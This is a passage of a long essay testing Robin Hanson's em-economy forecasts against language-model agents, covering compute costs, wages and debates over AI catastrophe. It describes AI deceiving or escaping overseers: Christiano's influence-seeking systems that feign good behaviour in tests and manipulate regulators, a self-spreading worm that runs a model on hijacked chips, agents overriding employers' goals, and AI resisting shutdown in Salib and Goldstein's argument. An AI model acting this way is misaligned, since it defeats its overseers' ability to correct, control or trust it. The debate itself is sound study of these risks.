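The AI half of Hanson's forecast has fared much worse. At the pace his informants described, AI should have covered another 2.5 to 5% of the distance to human ability in the ten years since the book came out. In those years it went from recognising pictures and winning board games to writing working software, drafting contracts and holding long conversations on almost any subject. People still disagree about how much distance is left, but AI clearly covered more than 5% of it.

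Hanson compared porting the brain's software with writing new software by hand, but he left out a third possibility, which was training. Engineers wrote a fairly short program that adjusted billions or trillions of numbers until a language model could predict text, and the model's abilities came from that process. The result isn't divided into neat modules, and its makers understand it poorly, which makes it more like Hanson's description of the brain than like the programs he was comparing it with. He was right that people couldn't write a mind by hand, but training let them build language models without copying a brain.

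Training a language model takes large amounts of computing power and text, but not the knowledge of brain cells that emulation requires. Companies could buy more computing power much more easily than they could buy recordings of living brains.

Human brains are still much larger than AI models, by Schons's estimate. The largest models of late 2025 had around a trillion adjustable numbers, about as many as a mouse brain would need if each of its 70 million neurons takes 10,000 numbers to describe. A human brain would need about a thousand times more. Schons doesn't claim that the numbers do equal work. A model the size of a mouse's brain can draft a contract, so the comparison shows more about how differently brains and models use their capacity than about which is ahead. In an Allen Institute article, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, he says that language models are "in a sense"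 brain simulators, since they reproduce behaviour without the architecture behind it.

Employers mostly care about behaviour. A client who wants a contract doesn't mind whether the software works internally like a lawyer, as long as the contract is good. The distinction between emulation and simulation is essential for studying disease, or for anyone who hopes to survive as an upload, but it has little value in the labour market.

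AI could also speed up emulation. AI systems more capable than any human could do the tracing and most of the experimental design, but technicians or robots would still have to slice, stain and photograph the tissue. Doing this to one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, according to the LessWrong memo, and any careful team would practise on mice first. The memo therefore estimates that emulation would take at least a year after advanced AI arrives. Schons also doubts that AI will greatly shorten the schedule, because many steps are limited by the speed of their chemistry and a failure in one can delay all the others.

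If advanced AI comes first and speeds up the development of emulation, ems would be looking for work in an economy that already had very capable software.

### Hanson's later defence

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argued that ems would find plenty of work even if AI had already taken over most human jobs. Some new technologies replace old ones almost completely, as air-conditioning has done in the large buildings of hot, rich countries, but in many other cases the old technology stays useful for a very long time. People still walk although they have cars, and build with wood although they have steel. Old technology tends to survive when tasks vary widely and both kinds of technology come in many forms.

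Mental work varies enormously, so Hanson expected human minds to remain the best choice for some of it. Humans' one great disadvantage is that their brains hardly improve while computers get cheaper every year. Ems would not have this disadvantage, because they would run on the same hardware as their competitors. Hanson therefore predicted that ems would win back many jobs that humans had recently lost to computers. He thought the book would remain "pretty relevant" even if ems earned only 10% of world income at first.

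The exception is the familiar story in which a few key insights suddenly put one research team far ahead of everyone else. Hanson called this "pretty crazy", because progress in computer science has never come in such a large jump. Without one, he expected AI to improve gradually, and he thought people worried about its risks could reasonably wait for clearer signs of trouble.

After working through this argument, Hanson raised his estimate that the book would be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%, and offered to bet on it at even odds. The 5% estimate, from the 2018 preface, required ems to arrive before any other human-level machine intelligence. The 80% bet starts when an em costs no more than the median human worker, and is about whether ems then earn more than some share of world income within some number of economic doublings. Hanson didn't specify the share or the number of doublings.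 The 80% claim could be true even if AI arrived 50 years before ems.

Language models are a problem for part of this defence because they are far more general than Hanson expected software to be. One model can translate, write programs and give legal advice. This makes AI look less like steel, which is good for some things and not others, and more like air-conditioning. But several companies built similar models within a few years of each other, so no single team has yet made the kind of leap he called crazy.

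The comparison with wood also has a weakness. Wood and walking survive mainly because they are cheap, while an em would be the expensive option for a long time. Today's AI systems can do a useful task on a tiny fraction of the 20,000 chips that one em might need. To win back a job, an em would have to do it much better, or customers would have to care that a human mind was doing it. Hanson thinks dealing with colleagues and clients will be part of most jobs. One of his readers replied that cash machines took over much of bank clerks' work, even though the clerks had social relationships with customers and the machines don't.

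Hanson's recent writing depends less on which technology comes first. His 2023 Quillette essays are about AIs, and his proposal for ending cultural drift covers both AIs and ems. Another reader of the defence, writing after language models had become common, thought the book's exact mechanism was unlikely but still found its economics useful for thinking about a world with abundant AI.

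## Which parts of the analysis apply to AI systems that can be copied?

Language-model agents are the closest thing we now have to ems. An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, letting it read files, write code or send messages until it finishes a task. *Welcome to the decade of Em* (Ozyrus, 2023), a short forum post, describes a hypothetical company that replaces its marketing department with a fleet of "Ems" built on AutoGPT, one of the first agent programs. The company keeps one human expert to check their work, then replaces him too once he is approving everything without changes.

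Some features of the em economy carry over to agents and others don't.

| | Ems | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Source of skill | Scan of one trained person | One large training run |
| Cost of another worker | Hardware and energy | Hardware and energy |
| Short-lived copies | Spurs | Almost every instance |
| Near-identical workers | About a thousand big clans | A few leading models |
| Who gets the pay | The em, who then pays rent and loans | Owners of the chips and the model |
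| Consent to copying | The person scanned | Nobody comparable |
| Changes to the mind | Small tweaks | Retraining whenever the developer likes |
| Abilities | Those of a skilled human | Superhuman at some tasks, poor at others |
| Source of values | A human life | Training |

### One training run, many workers

A developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, just as an investor in the em economy could spread the cost of training a lawyer over all her copies. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel finds signs of this at Anthropic. Its revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while AI companies' computing power has grown only threefold, so he infers strong economies of scale. The inference is shaky because Patel also reports that Anthropic's profit margins and the price of computing have risen,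 and revenue can outgrow computing power when customers pay more for each hour of it.

Copying an AI model takes only its file and a suitable chip. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark describes a prototype computer worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built around a language model small enough to run on a single chip. The worm breaks into other computers, runs the model on their chips, and uses it to plan the next break-in. A full attack succeeds about 37% of the time. Hanson's ems worry about thieves who copy trained minds, but this worm takes over other people's hardware, so its copies run without paying for it.

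Nearly every AI agent works like a spur. It starts from the same saved state as the others, does a task and stops. Whatever it learned is lost unless it left notes or the developer uses the record of its work to train a later model. The employer doesn't need Alexander's endless holidays to keep the copies fresh, because the saved state doesn't tire.

Agents can also be very fast and cheap. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that Epoch AI and METR, a group that measures AI abilities, asked models to rebuild existing programs without seeing their code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost roughly $10,000 to $80,000 at a salary of $250,000 a year. The task suited agents unusually well because they could run the original program and compare its output with their own, and few office jobs provide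 a perfect answer to check against.

Customers can buy faster AI systems, as Hanson expected for ems, but probably over a narrower range of speeds. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and chips that share the work on each piece lose time passing data to each other. With twice the hardware, it is therefore easier to run two copies of a model than one copy at twice the speed.

The AI Corner's *AI labs control world compute* reports an estimate that OpenAI can run the equivalent of about 10 million AI labourers this year, 100 million next year and a billion the year after. The estimate combines two yearly trends. Leading companies' computing power grows four- or fivefold, and the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds. Growing tenfold a year means doubling every three and a half months, which is slower than Hanson's monthly doubling but far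 faster than any human workforce has grown. The count depends heavily on how much computing the estimate treats as one labourer, and today's agents can't do everything a human employee does.

AI workers would belong to far fewer clans than the thousand Hanson describes. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. If each company relies on a few main models, a handful of "clans" could do much of the world's office work. An employer who found one em clan careless could hire from hundreds of others, but a weakness shared by the few leading AI models would be much harder to avoid.

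### Workers who can't refuse the pay

The most speculative step in Hanson's argument was that ems willing to work for less would replace his contract lawyer, who wanted more than the cost of her hardware. That step is unnecessary for AI agents, because companies own them and can decide to make more copies without asking them. Once agents can do a job, competition can push the price directly down to the cost of computing plus whatever the model's owner can charge. The wage argument is therefore stronger for agents than for ems, at least for jobs that agents can do.

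Freeing the agents would make little difference to this, since Hanson's growth model gives the same wage whoever owns the machines. If a law let agents keep their earnings, some could spend what they had left after paying for computing on running copies of themselves. The copies would compete for the same work until every free agent lived at subsistence, like an em.

Ownership matters more to the people whose skills the copies use. A lawyer can refuse to let anyone scan her brain, or demand a share of what her copies earn. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, most of whom never agreed to this use, and no single writer could have stopped the training by refusing. The developer receives the money that would have gone to a scanned lawyer and her clan of copies.

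Whether AIs own property also affects whether Hanson's case for the safety of human property applies to them. In Info-Tech's 2026 interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he extends to AIs his old argument that ems who shared our law and finance would be afraid to rob humans, because they might be robbed next. But an AI that owns nothing can't be robbed, so for now only its human owners have that reason to respect other people's property.

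### Retrained and uneven

Hanson expects engineers to make only small changes to ems, so an employer who wants a very different worker would have to find a different person to copy. AI developers can instead train an existing model further. For example, Sunday, a robotics start-up, says that once it had a strong general model, training it on a small amount of data from its own robots improved performance even in homes the robots had never entered.

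Hanson's reply to Alexander about mind tweaks doesn't work for AI agents. Hanson thought employers would keep most human habits because evolution had already tested them. An agent picks up some human habits from its training text, but its developer then rewards whatever is useful or sells well. There is little reason to expect agents to marry, take up religion or return to farmer values, as Hanson predicts for ems.

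Hanson told Info-Tech that ems are much easier to predict than other kinds of AI because we know so much about human brains, whereas language models could still develop in a vast number of ways. He thinks there is still "a substantial chance" that ems will be the first human-level AI. But he now fears that the em era will come later than he had hoped, mainly because he expects cultural drift to send civilisation into decline first. He defended the book by saying that if a hundred books about the future are worth having, one of them can cover a scenario with a 1% chance. In 2018 he made the same argument with twenty books and a 5% chance. The lower figure may not mean he has become less confident, because he described the 1% as a minimum.

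Agents haven't yet pushed pay down across the board, mainly because their abilities are uneven. Clark describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers, citing poorly motivated experiments, no new contribution and impenetrable writing. The agents had settled on an approach early and had trouble abandoning it. Two papers are a small sample. Clark also reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, which suggests that agents do best when people have stated the question precisely and can check the answer.

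Hanson's second growth model fits copyable AI systems better than his first. In it, the human wage depends on how much more productive people are than machines at the job on the border between human and machine work. If a machine worker costs $15,000 a year and a person in that job does as much as five of them, the wage is $75,000. If agents improve until a person does only as much as two, the wage falls to $30,000. The model also implies that expensive computing protects human wages. If the cost of a machine worker doubled to $30,000, someone who does as much as two of them could earn $60,000.

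### What a chip could earn

Patel thinks computing is about to become much more expensive. He writes that if a model as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, since employers pay engineers about that much. He puts this at 15 times the current spot price (the price of renting at short notice), which implies a current price of about $17,000 a year, or $1.90 an hour.

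As with the first ems, the high pay would go to whoever owned the chips, and it would last until factories caught up with demand. 2ooks' *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Dylan Patel attributes the threefold yearly growth in computing power to better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times), and AI taking over production lines that used to make chips for other devices (1.8 times). He expects the last of these to start running out by the end of 2027, when AI will use 86% of one leading type of production line. Without it, computing power would grow by only about 1.7 times a year. New factories also need machines that print the finest chip patterns. According to the summary, the only company that makes them builds about 70 a year and may reach 100 by 2030.

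Prices have moved in the direction Dwarkesh Patel expects. By his figures, spot prices have risen more than 40% since February 2026. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 newer chips, or about $11 an hour each, roughly double their spot price. According to the 2ooks summary, Dylan Patel says an H100 is worth more now than three years ago because better models do more valuable work on it.

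This breaks the trend of falling costs that the estimates of em wages relied on. If the trend had continued, a brain's worth of computing would now cost about $6,500 a year. At current spot prices, with the same assumptions about the brain and the chip, it costs about $10,000.

But a chip's $17,000 rent is still far below $250,000. If an H100 could already do an engineer's whole job, companies would bid for chips until the rent approached an engineer's salary. The actual rent suggests that agents can't do the whole job, or that they need many chips to do it.

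Patel's forecast also assumes that millions of extra engineers wouldn't make engineering much less valuable. He compares them to skilled immigrants, who most economists think don't lower wages in the long run because they specialise and come up with new ideas. He admits that the comparison may fail for such a large and sudden increase. The comparison is also weaker for copies because ten million instances of one model bring less variety than ten million people, and they don't spend their pay on houses and restaurants. One reader of the essay added that software is a special case because the work never leaves the computer. AI can speed up drug design, but extra computing doesn't much speed up the human trials that a drug still needs.

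Even if chips become more expensive, a given task may not. Suppose rents rise 15-fold over two years while the computing needed for the task falls by two-thirds each year. The task then costs about 1.7 times as much as today. A year later, if rents stay level, it costs about half as much as today. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* similarly predicts that a shortage will raise the price of the best models, while smaller and cheaper ones quickly catch up with what the best can do now. Expensive chips would therefore only briefly protect the job of a bookkeeper whose work today's best model can do.

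Patel expects computing to become cheap again once robots can turn sand and copper into computers, so his argument implies that Hanson's conclusion would still hold, only later. Cheaper machines also need not mean less money for their owners. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Over the same period, spending on computers rose as a share of the economy.

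### Who collects the money

When a client pays an AI agent to draft a contract, the owners of the chips and the owner of the model divide the money. Patel expects expensive chips to help the owner of the best model. Suppose an hour of computing costs $2, the owner of a good model adds $4, and the owner of a weaker one adds $1. The good model costs $6 an hour, twice the weaker one's $3. If an hour of computing costs $20 instead, the prices are $24 and $21, so the good model costs only 14% more. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect.

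Another reader objected that open Chinese models, which anyone can download, provide increasingly similar services at a fraction of the cost. Competition from them would limit what the leading companies can charge, but less so when chips are expensive. If chips cost $20 an hour, a free model that needs 20% more computing to do the same work costs $24, the same as the paid one.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tracks how money moves through a simulated country of 2,000 households, where robots come to do up to about 95% of routine tasks and AI up to about 99% of cognitive ones. Anyone can build more robots or buy more chips, so competition erodes the profit on both. But the company that owns the AI model keeps charging a licence fee, which Wossnig sets at a quarter of the value of cognitive work, or about an eighth of the country's output.

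If that company is foreign, the fee leaves the country, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of the country's capital. If the fee grows as AI takes over whole jobs, they end up owning nearly all of it. Taxes on company profits, robots or AI usage mostly miss the fee, but a levy on AI revenue earned in the country or a tax on licence payments sent abroad does reach it.

Wossnig's main result depends on a fee that he assumes in his model, and he says that without it, competition would leave no lasting surplus to tax. He points out that the leading AI companies still lose money overall, and that the fee will last only if a few companies keep control of the market. Patel estimates that Anthropic now makes a margin of over 80% on running one of its models, which is some evidence for such a fee, but that margin excludes training costs.

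If the fee does last, people who follow Hanson's advice to own shares will need to choose them carefully. A British investor with shares only in British factories would own assets whose profits competition reduces over time, while the lasting income went to the owners of an American AI company. The basic income Hughes proposes wouldn't fix this unequal ownership. In an earlier version of the simulation, without a separate AI fee, income tax and a basic income reduced the Gini coefficient for wealth (0 means equal wealth, 1 means one person owns everything) only from 0.63 to 0.58. A wealth tax reduced it to about 0.15, though partly because the simulated state could take over shares without driving down their price.

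The simulation can't show whether wages fall to the cost of computing. It treats AI as equipment that makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, whereas Hanson's machine workers can replace people entirely.

### Thinking and making

The economists Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Kording divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Empiricrafting's *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*, an interview about their model, reports that output and wages level off even if AI grows without limit. A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose output is

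Y = 2 / (1/I + 1/P)

where I is the output of the intelligence sector, P is the output of the physical sector, and both start at 1. Multiplying I by ten raises total output from 1 to about 1.8, and no amount of extra intelligence can raise it above 2. Hanson's economy avoids this limit because its factories make bodies as well as minds.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that if a technology can replace people in every task, human wages could fall below what people need to live on. Marinescu suggests preparing for two outcomes. If people lose jobs but can find others, governments could offer longer unemployment benefits, retraining and insurance against lower pay. If the jobs don't come back, she proposes a cash payment to the public, funded by a small tax on the digital sector.

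Carl Shulman doesn't expect the physical limit to last. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes a world in which companies run entirely by AIs drive out those that wait for human decisions, and people rush to build billions of robots. Growth would then depend on how quickly the machines could copy everything they are made of, which Shulman thinks could take a few months or less. This is close to Hanson's factory argument, but without ems.

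Agents are improving quickly at controlling robots. In August 2025, Anthropic found that Claude couldn't make a four-legged robot do a set of tasks by itself, and people working with Claude needed 181 minutes. In May 2026, a newer Claude model did all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes. Anyone with the file can copy software in seconds, but building more robots takes precision gears, which Denain and Rivière expect to run short if demand suddenly jumps.

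## Does competition among many AI systems make catastrophe less likely?

Hanson expects machines to do nearly all mental work eventually. He thinks many companies will sell AI systems of similar ability, and that competition and law will limit the harm any one system can do, as they limit firms and armies today. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have argued that one system could pull far ahead of the others. Other critics accept that there will be many rival systems but argue that this could still end in catastrophe.

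### Can one project outrun the world?

Alexander complained in his Slate Star Codex review that in a book full of weird ideas, the local intelligence explosion was the only one Hanson rejected as too weird. The 2018 paperback has a section on the subject, called Foom. Hanson had explained his reasons for rejecting the idea in a 2014 Overcoming Bias post about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Hanson finds it hard to believe that a machine built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go, within weeks, from usually losing to one person with ordinary tools to taking over the world. A project that started with a millionth of the world's resources would have to double about 20 times to match everyone else, or once every 34 hours to do it in four weeks. He grants that better software makes it easier to write more software. But companies usually sell access to their improvements, so this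 feedback helps their rivals too. A project that kept its improvements secret would earn no money from them to fund further growth.

Hanson also doubts that a single insight could greatly improve intelligence, by which he means average ability across many mental tasks. He thinks brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, and that a system good at most tasks would probably need thousands of good ones. A project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets would fall far short of the innovation needed to improve that many. He compares the idea of a single breakthrough to what someone in the year 1000 might picture on hearing that industry was coming and would involve iron and coal: a blacksmith forging an industry by himself.

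One reader replied that the biggest changes often come from asking a different question. Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in a maternity ward by getting doctors to wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean transformed shipping by moving whole boxes instead of loose cargo. But these examples fit Hanson's view quite well, because most doctors rejected Semmelweis's findings, and shipping companies took decades to switch to containers, which then benefited trade worldwide.

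Hanson argues that innovation in general is rarely "lumpy", meaning it rarely comes in big jumps. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field if you measure it by how often people cite each paper. In his Quillette essay *What are reasonable AI fears?*, he argued that a local explosion needs three rare things: a very lumpy advance, a technology that improves abilities broadly, and a project that keeps it secret for a long time. A forum reader answered that an AI able to improve itself might well produce both of the first two. If each had a 1% chance, both would happen one time in 10,000 if they were unrelated, but closer to one time in 100 if one usually led to the other.

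An economist writing in Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and without one dominant first mover. He was surprised only that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

Language models have since weakened the argument about modules. Hanson wrote in 2014 that a project would have to get much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small project. But a single training run can improve a language model at many of them at once. His observation that good software ideas usually have to wait until hardware is cheap enough has held up better. Training the leading models takes so much computing power that a small, unknown project is unlikely to surprise everyone. The more realistic worry is that one of a few very large companies, which already control much of the world's computing power, pulls ahead of the others.

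Hanson made an exception for ems, because he thought brain emulation might produce a sudden gain. An em that almost works isn't very useful, and the first working em would give machines skills that people already have, without anyone having to invent them. A company is therefore more likely to gain a sudden lead with ems than with gradually improving AI, at least until its competitors have working ems too.

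### "AI Risk, Again"

Hanson restated his position in the Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk, Again* in March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. He extrapolated from past eras of economic growth that the world economy will probably go through another transition in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. He expects this transition to take about ten years, which he thinks is long enough for ordinary testing to reveal systems that don't do what their owners want.

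Hanson argued that many things would have to happen for a local explosion to kill everyone. A single venture would have to find one extremely powerful innovation and stop its rivals from using it. The resulting system would need its own goals and plans, and would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems. It would also have to behave as its owners wished in tests and then depart from their wishes almost completely, without anyone noticing in time. Hanson accepted that this was logically possible but thought people greatly overestimated its probability.

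*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a blog post by a writer who shares Yudkowsky's fears, questions the use of historical trends. It argues that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York could wipe out humanity, you would work out what that much energy does. You would ignore the many years that past economic transitions took, even if that trend disagreed with the physics. The post also argues that a superintelligent system could build its own productive economy from scratch, so it wouldn't matter how firms normally share innovations.

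Hanson replied in the comments that the blogger offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would advance. That is fair, because nobody has a calculation for self-improving AI like the ones physicists have for bombs. But his own basis is weak, because it is the same handful of past transitions he uses to forecast growth.

Hanson and his critics also draw different lessons from those transitions. Hanson points out that large parts of the world grew together each time, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. But our species began as a small population in Africa, and all other human species are now gone. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), Hanson explained that those species lost out because they couldn't share our innovations well, whereas later societies could copy farming and industry from each other. If he is right, the outcome with AI depends heavily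 on whether people could still use what AI systems invent. A company can buy a drug designed by an AI without understanding it, but would find it harder to copy a research method that only works at a thousand times human speed.

Hanson also pointed out to the blogger that superintelligence can't explain why an AI's owners failed to notice its early growth, since the AI wasn't yet superintelligent. One reply was that the owners might fail to notice anyway. In 2023, developers had no agreed way to measure dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop a training run when a model reached them. Even if such a stop worked, managers might decide to continue the training.

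### Taxis, armies and insurance

Hanson thinks large organisations are already something like superintelligences, since they can do far more than any one person. He thinks they are hard to control but that competition between them keeps them tolerable. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a June 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that people mostly help and harm each other through relationships, such as those between employer and worker or landlord and tenant. An employer can't exploit workers much if the workers can go elsewhere. Hanson expects AI systems to take over many of these roles and to face the same limits, since each would have rivals and people would have AI advisers of their own.

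Hanson gives the example of an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, could do more damage by ignoring its owners, but people have long experience of human managers and generals who do the same. Hanson doesn't feel especially threatened when somebody else loses control of their firm. For things that can hurt bystanders, such as cars and planes, he thinks liability insurance would be enough.

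The taxi example works because passengers can see that no car has come. The insurance argument works for accidents that insurers can afford to cover, but no insurer could cover a pandemic or a war, and extinction would leave nobody to make a claim. Coups also harm outsiders more often than Hanson allows, since generals who seize power sometimes attack neighbouring countries.

The people in an organisation also restrain it, even when it faces little competition. Accountants report fraud, soldiers refuse to fire on crowds, and employees quit. A firm whose accountants, guards and managers were all copies of one AI model might have none of these restraints. Hanson thought coordination problems would hold back a very powerful AI, but developers can retrain every copy of a model at once, which no chief executive can do to a workforce. The record of large organisations is therefore weaker evidence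 about AI organisations than he suggests.

### Easy goals and hard ones

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also doubts that failure will look like one malicious machine taking everyone by surprise. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work, but it can't use this method to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

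Machine learning widens this difference because it can search through a huge number of ways to reach a measurable goal. Christiano imagines police systems that reduce reported crime, at first by preventing crimes and eventually by suppressing complaints. Companies would raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. For a while, people would notice such problems and find better measures, but the systems would become too complicated for them to keep up. People would get richer and might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

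One of Christiano's examples applies to Hanson's hope that shares will protect humans. Christiano distinguishes between increasing your wealth on paper and increasing your real control over resources. Investors might own increasingly profitable companies while their AI advisers manipulated them into thinking that their money was changing the world. A retired human in the em economy could likewise have a fortune in shares and no way to check what the companies were doing.

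In the second half of his essay, Christiano describes a more violent ending. Training keeps systems that perform well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well in order to gain more of it, so good performance doesn't show which systems can be trusted. Influence-seeking systems would be useful and look harmless until people depended on them too much to recover from a widespread failure. Then a war or a natural disaster might make a few systems misbehave, which would set off others. People could also lose control quietly. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that nobody carried it out.

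This resembles the selection of values among ems, where the clans that most want to spread leave the most copies. But ems begin with human motives, which people have a lifetime's practice judging. A trained system could have motives unlike any person's, and it may learn to imitate the motives its testers are looking for.

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias that economists already have a large literature on "agency", the problem of getting someone you hire to do what you want. Agents who know things their employer doesn't can earn extra pay, called agency rents, and some of the potential value is lost. Hanson thinks these losses plausibly grow in proportion to everything else. If an assistant who produces $100 of value costs you $10 in rents and mistakes, one who produces $1,000 might cost you $100, and you would still be ten times better off. Christiano's argument requires the losses to grow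 so much faster than the gains that people end up far worse off. Hanson says that nothing in the literature supports this, and that its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which are as smart as an agent can be.

Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects the child would do better with smarter agents. Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483, and within three months the uncle who was supposed to protect him had taken the crown. One case doesn't refute the principal-agent models, but they usually assume that a court will enforce the contract, and Edward's uncle was powerful enough to ignore any court.

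*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a 2020 study co-written by Tom Davidson, took up Hanson's challenge. Its premise is that economists' models can test Christiano's story if they capture the relevant parts of it. They may not, because they describe how well agents can serve employers who understand the deal, and Christiano is worried about employers who don't. There is also a little direct evidence from AI agents. In the comments on Hanson's post, the researchers Phelps and Ranson reported that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their employer's objectives in a simple online shopping task. This is ordinary agency failure, which Hanson expects, and it is little evidence of whether the losses would outgrow the gains.

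### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks competition itself could cause a catastrophe. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes a "production web". Several companies sell software that advises managers, and it works so well that it begins to replace them. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing retire their workers on generous terms and start trading mainly with each other, because human-run companies are too slow. Eventually, these firms need nothing from anyone outside the web.

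At first, people would get plenty of cheap goods. That would make the companies hard to challenge in court because, as Critch notes, antitrust cases depend on whether consumers are worse off. Countries with strict rules would loosen them or fall behind. By the time everyone agreed that the companies' goals conflicted with human survival, people would depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies would gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

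Critch then retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed, with the same ending each time. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, whoever is in front. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same end whichever participants carry out each step. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going, so correcting or closing one company would change little. He recommends building AI systems with strong preferences against harming humanity and reducing the pressure to compete.

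The production web looks much like Hanson's economy, with factories that make their own workers, humans retired on comfortable incomes, and machines that need nature less than people do. It is also close to Alexander's ascended economy, which Critch cites. The biggest difference from Hanson's economy is that his is full of ems who want things, including courts that protect their savings, while in the production web there may be nobody inside the companies who cares about property law.

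Ownership is a weak point in Critch's story too. Humans own the companies at the start, and their boards are worried, so they could vote to stop using the software. Critch expects that any company or country that did so would lose out to those that didn't. That is plausible for a single company, but governments sometimes agree to limit competition, as they did when they banned ozone-destroying chemicals. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that limiting dangerous AI is as infeasible as people suppose. She notes that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race to build it themselves say it poses a huge and imminent risk.

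### When nobody needs people

Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence* compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars did the same work more cheaply. Unlike horses, humans own capital and could become very rich as the economy grew, but they could lose that capital through war, theft or fraud. Much of the chapter describes an economy of copied minds like the one Hanson describes. Bostrom differs from Hanson mainly in thinking that competition might not last, because one power could still take over after the transition or rivals could unite by treaty.

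*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how people could lose control without a takeover or a rebellion. States need taxes, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Firms need workers and customers. Voting and shopping give people some direct control over states and firms, but these institutions also serve people because they can't function without human participation. If AI systems did the work, produced the tax revenue and fought the wars, that reason would disappear. People's direct control would then weaken too. Firms that no longer needed workers could spend their money on changing the law, and a state that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to listen to their objections.

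Some oil-rich governments already give a hint of this. They can pay officials and soldiers without taxing the public much, and many have felt little need to consult the public. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it was already a democracy and still needed its citizens to do nearly everything else.

The same mechanism would affect biological humans in the em economy. Em cities would need ems as workers and taxpayers but would hardly need humans. Under Hanson's speed-weighted voting, a kilo-em would have a thousand times as many votes as a human. Hanson relies on shared courts and property to protect people who are no longer useful. Kulveit and colleagues would ask why the courts should go on protecting people whom nobody with power needs. In Hanson's world there is at least an answer, which is that slow, retired ems would need the same protection. An economy of AI systems that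 never retire wouldn't have that group.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted in an online reply that this would happen if developers learned to make each AI do what its user wants, because people would then have AI representatives to look after their interests. Hanson made a similar point in his remark about AI advisers. In another 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complained that people who dismiss the problem tend to assume another part of society will solve it. When he asks about the economy, they say the state will redistribute the money, and when he asks about the state, they rely on some other part of society to keep it in check.

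Good advisers would help against manipulation, Christiano's main worry, but they would help less with bargaining. A worker can threaten to strike because somebody needs her work. If nobody did, her adviser could explain exactly how she was losing influence, but she would have nothing to withhold. Its best advice would be to secure her rights while her work was still needed.

Hanson's more general answer is that these worries, like worries about future values, are mostly fears of change. In the 2022 post, he compared them with fears about immigration or giving young people too much freedom, and said that people who hold them should try to slow all change. But immigrants and young people need a working society, and their societies need them.

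### Contracts with machines

If people's safety depends on shared law, AI systems might need a place in it. Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists Hanson's main writings on the subject, beginning with the 2009 post "Prefer Law to Values". Hanson had already warned against making ems property in 1994.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people and AI systems with different goals could be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is the best choice for each side whatever the other does. The law treats AI systems as property that their owners can switch off, so a system with its own goals would have little to lose by resisting. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages.

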